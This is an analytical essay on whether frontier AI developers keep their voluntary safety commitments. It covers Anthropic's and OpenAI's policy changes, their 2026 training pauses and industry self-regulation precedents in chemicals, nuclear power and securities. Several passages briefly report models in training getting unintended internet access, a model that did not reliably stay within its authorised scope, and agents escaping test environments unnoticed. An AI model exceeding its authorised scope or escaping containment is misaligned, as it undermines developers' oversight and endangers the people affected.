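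This leaves two stable outcomes: either every developer waits or none does. A rumour could be enough to move them from one to the other. Even if A intends to wait, hearing that B doubts A will wait gives A a reason to expect B to release early. A then prepares its own early release, and B's doubt turns out to be correct.

Schelling proposed overcoming mistrust by taking small steps. Two people who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does too will both be afraid to pay first. If they divide the money into many small payments, neither ever risks more than one payment, and each payment gives the other person a reason to continue. Developers could similarly extend a delay one week at a time, with evaluators confirming each week that the others were still waiting. This would work less well at the moment of release, since a developer can launch a model in an afternoon and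 get the entire gain at once.

The evaluators would also have to see things that rivals can't, such as how a developer uses an unreleased model internally. So it makes sense for Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators unconditionally but keep the slowdown conditional, because the evaluators could provide the evidence needed to tell whether the condition has been met. They can do that only if Anthropic's rivals also accept embedded evaluators and the developers trust one another's evaluators.

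A developer that says only competition prevents it from slowing down could make that claim easier to test by publishing a promise to slow down if its rivals do. The promise would name the rivals, the evidence the developer would accept that they had slowed down, and the outsider who would judge that evidence. The developer would want antitrust advice before publishing it. If the rivals then met the condition and the developer did not slow down, everyone could see that it had broken its promise.

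## Whether developers have kept their promises

The theory of commitment predicts that a developer will keep promises that require little sacrifice and try to avoid keeping those that require a lot. Developers have made public safety promises since 2023, so there is now a record to compare with that prediction. Researchers have scored companies on several sets of these promises. The acts of restraint that required the most sacrifice came in the second half of 2026, too late for those studies to include.

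### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies, including Apple, which signed in 2024, on the eight commitments of 2023. It splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

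OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80% and Google 77%, while the average was 53% and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst at showing that they protect their models' weights from theft, with an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero. (The paper elsewhere gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 67%.)

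A zero means that the researchers found too little evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. It doesn't prove that the company broke its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent defences against theft has good reason to keep quiet about them.

The method can also overstate companies' compliance. Companies that make no images or audio passed the watermarking indicators automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they already had a commercial reason to advertise that.

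### The Seoul commitments

The signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had until the February 2025 summit in Paris to publish their safety frameworks. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

Publishing a framework is the simplest part of the agreement and easy to check, and private compliance does not excuse a company that fails to publish. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the number of signatories had grown to twenty, and eight of them (40%), including all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework.

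It is much harder to tell whether the other twelve followed the frameworks they published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. More importantly, they found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

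An outside reviewer could reduce this problem by first converting each commitment into specific controls, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests. If a company promises "appropriate monitoring" of internal use, for example, the control might require it to log every session and have a person examine each serious alert within a day. The reviewer could then count the missed alerts. However, if the company writes the controls, it can choose ones it already meets.

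### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers how safely companies behave, whether or not they have promised to do so. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies.

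Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Developer | White House commitments, evidence to December 2024 | Safety Index, evidence to June 2026 |
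|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |

These results are compatible because the White House commitments mostly covered research, reporting and internal processes. A company could meet nearly all of them and still fall far short of what the experts think powerful AI requires.

The Index relies on public information and a voluntary survey, which five of the nine companies returned. The institute has to assume that official statements are true. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute's own politics also affect the scoring a little, because companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against developing superintelligence. A reader who disagrees with that statement could reasonably discount the grades.

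The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous limits. This finding depends less on the reviewers' opinions than others in the Index, because anyone can compare the published policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

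### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and specified how capable a model could become before it needed the next level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 text as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

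Anthropic had loosened some details before it dropped the pledge. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its third-level security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic said that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the dangers in question mostly didn't depend on it. This may well be correct, but outsiders couldn't tell whether that analysis or the launch date prompted the change.

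Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, promises to delay development in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
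- **All its serious competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every developer with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

"Highly capable" is a demanding threshold, and Anthropic decides whether it has been met. Either Anthropic's models must be able to replace all of its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

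The policy therefore requires no delay in the most common kind of race, where a rival is close behind and has poor or unknown safeguards. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead in such a race largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already create, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

Anthropic gives a serious reason for the change. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest models. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member described the old approach as tying the company "to the mast". The image is awkward for the defence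 because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't abandon his plan when he heard the Sirens.

Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The company released itself from the pledge before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

In some respects, the new policy subjects Anthropic to more outside scrutiny than the old one did. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. The Trust can demand an outside review of a report and must approve the reviewers. About once a year, a third party will check whether the company followed its procedures. But Anthropic has to obtain a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

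Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what the promise was. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close outside observers believe it did, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Anthropic can answer that the policy always allowed amendments and that it announced this one openly. But its critics are right about the effect. People trusted the pledge because they expected it to hold under intense competition, and Anthropic cited competition as its reason for removing it. The board can make the next change the same way. It must consult the Trust but doesn't need its consent, and the public may not learn of the change until the day it takes effect.

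California law now limits this freedom a little. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it and to publish their reasons for any material change. But Anthropic says it handles such legal requirements in separate documents, so the state may have no power to enforce the company's better-known policy.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's equivalent is the *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

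The same version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements after a rival's risky release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out four conditions for doing so. The company must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

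OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it confirms that a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay begins only once it has good evidence about its rivals. This difference could matter a lot, since developers usually know little about each other's unreleased models.

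OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the four conditions. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end management's power to overrule the group. The most useful condition is the duty to acknowledge an adjustment, because a leaked document or a departing employee could expose one that OpenAI kept secret.

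Whether a developer has kept its promises can depend on who interprets them, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework required. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. An outside judge would settle the dispute only if California's attorney general sued.

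Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August. The clause about rivals is worth checking in any new version, especially the promise to announce when the clause is used.

### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence in the developers' favour is what they did after the summer's break-ins. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had Critical cybersecurity capability. The company suspended any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later with its advanced cyber abilities restricted.

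OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for good results. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. That month, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

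On 20 September a configuration error gave a model in training at OpenAI limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It cut the models off from the internet before resuming training on 1 October (date from The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

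On 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay was the company's largest and did not follow an incident. Its purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

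In every case the company itself decided to stop. The table shows whether it had to, and who could have made it.

| Restraint | Did an earlier rule require it? | Who could have imposed it if management had refused? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits on Astra work, August | Partly. The framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, which OpenAI had not yet confirmed | OpenAI's board |
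| OpenAI's two-week training pause, August | No published rule specified a pause | OpenAI's board |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training, August | Neither situation in its policy that requires a delay appears to have applied | Anthropic's board |
| OpenAI's 11-day stop, September | No published rule specified a stop | OpenAI's board |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Possibly. The framework bars release until OpenAI has reduced the risk, but the company cites only its "safety standards" | The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee; the European Commission, for the EU market |
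| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November to January | Neither situation in its policy that requires a delay appears to have applied | Anthropic's board |

The US government might have tried another emergency export control, but no American official had standing authority to stop a training run on safety grounds.

OpenAI wrote some of its rules after it had acted. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published eight days after the September incident, says that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. At the time, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this, but by November it required an approved safety justification for any research task in which a model acts as an agent. If OpenAI keeps to that requirement when a launch is urgent, that will be better evidence of its commitment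 than the pauses are.

### What the restraint cost

Some of what developers gave up is fairly clear. OpenAI lost training time on its best models and postponed a product. Its new monitoring increased the computing needed during development by about 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance work, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic let smaller research projects continue, which will recover some of the lost time.

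Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic kept releasing products that customers could buy, including a new model ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not explain the increase.

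The same commentary mentions that Anthropic had already told investors, in a registration document filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Investors can't check the dates themselves, but a false statement in the document could bring lawsuits and penalties, which makes it much more likely that the delay was real.

OpenAI's pauses are harder to interpret because they followed embarrassing failures. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, so stopping may simply have been good business. The decision is no less responsible for that, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety and profit clearly conflicted. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence because no incident forced it.

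These decisions support Bengio's claim that companies could slow down if they wanted to. Two leading developers stopped important work for weeks at a time, without a treaty or waiting for every rival to agree. But the decisions don't show that either company could stop for a year. Anthropic's argument about unilateral pauses is much more plausible for a delay longer than the company's lead.

### Lobbying and political spending

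Companies also influence the laws that could make their promises binding. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Its evidence ends in June, before OpenAI changed its position on state bills in September.

The sharpest contrast is between OpenAI's stated support for New York's RAISE Act and its president's political spending. In August 2025 the president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that favours one national framework over separate state laws. The group started with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, which OpenAI later said it had supported. Brockman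 used his own money, so this doesn't prove that the company was insincere. But a legislator considering a strict bill might well pay more attention to the attack on Bores than to a company's endorsement.

Anthropic's spending matches its public position more closely. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Critics can object that a wealthy developer benefits from rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford, but the donation was still meant to make regulation more likely.

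OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million. These totals don't show what the companies lobbied for, and the reports list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed but usually not which side the company took. The amendments a company requested would be much better evidence, and a developer that wants legislators to believe its public appeals could publish them.

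### What would count as proof

To show that it can bind itself, a developer would need to write a rule before knowing which model the rule would delay, then follow it even though doing so required a substantial sacrifice. An outsider would also need to be able to determine whether the developer had complied.

None of the cases so far meets all of these conditions. The White House commitments were written down and outsiders scored them, but most were easy to keep. Anthropic's November delay was expensive, but no earlier rule required it and no outsider decides when it can end. The White House Accord's first deadlines, at the end of December, will provide more evidence, though hiring an auditor costs a large developer very little.

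Anthropic has also started an experiment that comes closer. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule is definite, and an embedded evaluator could check the company's logs for violations. But Anthropic gives up little by following it, and safety research is exempt, with Anthropic deciding what counts.

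A better test could come in January. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay if security has not improved enough. The company could publish the security standard it wants to meet and let an outside assessor decide whether it has done so. If the assessor said no, Anthropic would have to keep waiting, perhaps while OpenAI or Google launched a stronger model.

A single success would be only modest evidence, because a company can choose a convenient time to submit to a test. Several successes would be more convincing, especially if in one of them the developer delayed a launch even though it thought the assessor was wrong.

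## How industry self-regulation worked in other sectors

An industry body is supposed to put pressure on its members to accept an assessor's decisions, even ones they think are wrong. A developer might accept such a decision if its competitors had agreed to the same assessor and would be harmed by letting it ignore the ruling. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told a trade publication that "self-regulation is not viable" (quoted in Kahn). Chemical manufacturers, nuclear power operators and stockbrokers have all tried it, and their results differ enough to show when he is likely to be right.

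### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Polls found that Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In 1989 the industry's US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members.

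The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but set no target for how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none for this in the programme's first decade.

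*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two ways a self-regulation programme can fail. Bad companies may join to hide among good ones, which economists call adverse selection. Companies may also join and then not do what the programme requires, which is a form of moral hazard.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, looked for both problems in government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then estimated how much each plant would normally emit given its size and type of product, and counted it as dirtier than its peers if it emitted more.

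Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. Total emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the improvement sped up only among non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but this test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore confident that membership hadn't helped, but cautious about saying that it had done harm.

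Companies' reasons for joining may also have skewed their results. If companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution, they might have improved slowly even without the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this by using influences on a company's decision to join that had little to do with the plant they were measuring. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner to join, which would also enrol the owner's plant in Louisiana. The Louisiana plant is then a fairer test, provided improvements in New Jersey don't spread to it. Using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme.

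That figure is less certain than it looks. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat smaller sample and found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of its tests and increases of 7–9% in a few. In both studies, membership didn't reduce pollution, but the evidence that it increased pollution is weaker.

The programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the statistical method. Companies may have had more reason to prevent accidents because an explosion costs the plant's owner a lot of money and embarrasses the whole industry, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

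### What outside certification added

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to Lenox's findings by saying that the association had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed outside certification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with helping the programme "achieve its promise".

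Later studies don't show that certification fulfilled that promise. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit but would probably have detected a large one.

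This is probably because certifiers mainly checked whether a company had the right management system. A company could pass by having a waste-reduction plan, a manager in charge of it and minutes of every meeting, even if it hadn't cut its chlorine releases. The White House Accord's auditors could run into the same problem.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 frightened nuclear companies more than Bhopal frightened chemical companies. Electricity can come from other sources, so the public could demand the closure of every reactor. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," one chief executive told his peers. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which the political scientist Joseph Rees named after this remark, describes a surprisingly successful attempt at self-regulation that began when the industry founded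 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979.

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) gives the most detailed official description of INPO's work. About 20 inspectors visited each nuclear site every two years. A third of them worked permanently for INPO, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection alone. They studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where they might watch operators handle a simulated emergency. INPO avoided checklists because it wanted inspectors to judge how people worked.

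INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives and showed them every plant's grade. Any executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. One chief executive told Rees that the numbers hit "right between the eyeballs" and called the method "management by embarrassment" (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

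Bad grades also cost plant owners money. Owners insured their sites through a mutual company they owned together, which could see INPO's grades and charged less for plants with good ones. The insurer also required owners to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. Federal rules require operators to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident, so a company that left INPO could have put its right to run a reactor at risk. According to the commission, no company had ever tried to leave.

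### The regulator behind INPO

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of relying on embarrassment without government enforcement. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, and operators were sleeping on duty. INPO sent more inspectors and stern letters, and its president met the owner's chief executive, but the problems persisted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

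Peach Bottom ran for more than two years after INPO first found the problems, until the NRC shut it down. The industry remembers the case as proof of INPO's power, and the panel did help to remove managers whom the NRC might have left in place. The NRC is also much larger than INPO, which had about 400 staff, while Taylor and Wolak put the NRC's at about 4,000. When the oil industry considered copying INPO, the co-chairman of the spill commission said that any such body would have to operate in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

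A regulator in the background may not act. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that his agency had given in to industry pressure. Taylor and Wolak also note complaints that the NRC leaves much of its oversight to INPO. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

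### Whether INPO made reactors safer

Much of the evidence for INPO's success comes from people who worked with it. Its own index of plant performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004, but that isn't an independent test. Taylor and Wolak cite better evidence, a 1996 study by Paul David and colleagues that found unplanned shutdowns became much less likely after Three Mile Island. The plants where shutdowns had been most likely improved most, as one would expect if INPO was pressing the weakest plants to improve.

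Other changes could explain part of this improvement. The NRC tightened its oversight after the accident, better operators took over more plants, and some states began to pay owners more for reactors that ran reliably. Unplanned shutdowns lose revenue, so owners had a reason to prevent them even if they cared little about safety. These causes are hard to separate because nearly every operator joined INPO at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because many chemical companies stayed out and could be compared with its members.

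INPO originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but Rees thought their diplomatic wording showed that inspectors were "pulling their punches". INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and its chief executive says that discussions became more candid. This restriction may make sense for the operators, but it means that people who live near a reactor can't see its grade.

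### How Nasdaq's dealers kept prices wide

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, already had compulsory membership, the power to expel members and SEC supervision. It also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where competing dealers posted the prices at which they would buy and sell each share. Dealers made their money from the spread, the gap between those two prices.

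Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Dealers in similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges used all eight fractions. If every dealer avoids odd eighths, the spread between buying and selling prices can't be narrower than a quarter of a dollar. At that spread, someone who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would pay $125 more than at a spread of one eighth.

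Christie and Schultz suspected tacit collusion but couldn't prove it from their data. Newspapers reported their study on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly started quoting prices in odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by almost half. This change was hard to explain without collusion.

In August 1996, the SEC published an investigation which found that dealers had harassed colleagues who narrowed the spread, either by telephoning them or by refusing to trade with them. The NASD had seen signs of the practice as early as 1990 but failed to investigate properly. Meanwhile, it had pursued small trading firms whose methods cost the big dealers money, because those dealers had too much influence over its disciplinary work.

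The NASD settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give at least half the seats on its board to people from outside the industry. It had already begun moving its regulatory work into a subsidiary separate from the Nasdaq market. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against 24 dealers. The settlement required them to let monitors listen to samples of their traders' calls. Investors later won about $1 billion from the dealers. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

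### When an industry disciplines its members

| Condition | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | NASD before 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong. The public blamed the whole industry for Bhopal | Very strong. One accident could close every plant | Weak. Few investors noticed the wide spreads |
| Could the body see breaches? | Barely. Companies assessed themselves | Usually. Inspectors spent two weeks at each site | Yes. It had every dealer's quotes |
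| Could it expel a member? | Yes, but it never did so for breaking the codes | In effect, because losing membership put insurance at risk | Yes, and expulsion would close the business |
| Could a government step in? | Partly. Regulators enforced pollution law but not the codes | Yes. The NRC could close a plant | Yes. The SEC supervised the NASD, but acted only after outsiders exposed the practice |

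On paper, the NASD had the best tools for enforcing its rules. Its dealers were also very good at disciplining one another, but they did so to protect their own profits, punishing dealers who offered investors better prices.

The same reasoning explains much of the record in the nuclear and chemical industries. An accident at one reactor would have hurt every other operator, so operators wanted INPO to be strict with the careless ones. Chemical companies had a similar interest in preventing one another's explosions, but much less interest in cutting routine emissions. An industry body protects the public most reliably when a member's misconduct also harms the other members.

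Even then, members may prefer to hide the misconduct. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can defend an industry's reputation by changing what people think of a problem without fixing it. Outsiders discovered the failures of Responsible Care and the NASD because they could get the data. Federal law made chemical plants report their emissions, and researchers could study Nasdaq's prices.

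### What frontier AI has and lacks

Frontier developers share a reputation to some extent. After the summer's break-ins, legislators proposed rules for all of them, so OpenAI's mistakes could also hurt Anthropic and Google. But customers who lose faith in one developer can move to another. When Washington cut off Fable 5 in June, Anthropic took the immediate loss, and its rivals could have gained customers.

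Developers also face more competition than nuclear operators did when INPO began. Most utilities then had a local monopoly and regulators set their prices, so they gained little by taking risks. Taylor and Wolak worried that this was changing because some plants had started selling power on open markets, where the price could briefly jump from about $55 to $3,000 a megawatt-hour. Running a reactor costs about $15 a megawatt-hour, so a 1,000-megawatt plant would earn around $40,000 above its running costs in a normal hour but almost $3 million at the peak price. An owner with a worrying fault would find it hard to shut down during that hour. A developer with a finished model and a rival about to launch faces that temptation all the time.

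Breaches are also harder to see in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops sending power to the grid, but an agent can escape a test environment without anyone outside the company noticing. INPO partly solved this problem by borrowing inspectors from other operators. A plant in another state had few commercial secrets for them to steal, whereas an engineer on loan from Google would learn a great deal inside OpenAI. A developer-run body would therefore need inspectors who don't work for a competitor, such as the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to accept.

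Insurance might make expulsion from the three companies' planned Standards Authority a stronger penalty. If governments required developers to insure against the damage their agents cause, and insurers demanded membership of the Authority, developers would find it harder to leave. A mutual insurer would also give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But nuclear insurers had decades of operating experience and limits on liability, and nobody yet knows how to price the risk that an AI agent will damage a thousand companies at once.

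The US government can step in, as the June directive showed, but developers couldn't have predicted what would trigger that order. The NRC's authority was more useful to INPO because operators knew it existed and roughly when the agency would use it. The FRONTIER Act would create something closer to the NRC's authority. Until it or a similar law passes, a developer that ignores the Authority can reasonably hope to face no consequences.

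These conditions suggest that the Authority's members would probably share advice on securing test environments and press a careless member to improve, since all of them would benefit from fewer break-ins. They would have less reason to publish one another's incidents, and the Authority would find it even harder to get a member to delay a profitable launch.

### Where the analogies break down

These industries are arguably too different from frontier AI to predict how it will behave. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, nobody has settled how to measure the danger, and the products change every few months. Not all of these differences make self-regulation harder.

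Having few companies mostly helps when self-regulation begins. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups cooperate more easily because one or two members may care enough about the result to contribute more than their share. A few companies can also agree quickly on details such as an incident form. But they can collude more easily too. Nasdaq's dealers kept spreads wide even in popular stocks with dozens of competing dealers. A small group of AI developers could collude by setting safety standards that keep out smaller rivals.

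The lack of an agreed way to measure risk is a more serious problem. If experts disagree about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer can always find one who says the risk is low. INPO's history gives some reason for hope, since it started without an inspection method and developed one over several years, relying on experienced engineers' judgement in the meantime. But AI researchers lack the broad agreement about what makes a model safe that reactor engineers had about plants. Until they reach it, the Authority's findings would be easier to defend if it inspected things people can already check, such as whether a test environment is really cut off from the internet.

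Rapid change in AI favours an industry body over a legislature, but it also makes INPO's method less useful. Reactors change slowly enough for an inspection every two years to be informative, while an AI developer could release several generations of models between visits. Inspectors would have to visit far more often or stay permanently, and they would learn more from a developer's working practices, which change more slowly than its models.

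Some lessons still apply after a model is replaced, but sharing them may not be enough. OpenAI's configuration error in September came after Anthropic had reported a similar one. INPO circulates warnings about mistakes at nuclear plants, and it can also send inspectors to check whether other plants have acted on those warnings.

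## Who should govern the body, choose the auditors and pay

The nuclear industry paid for INPO's inspectors, but the inspectors could still be strict because an accident at one plant threatened every operator. AI developers have less to fear from one another's mistakes, so the Standards Authority that three of them are planning would need other ways to keep its inspectors strict.

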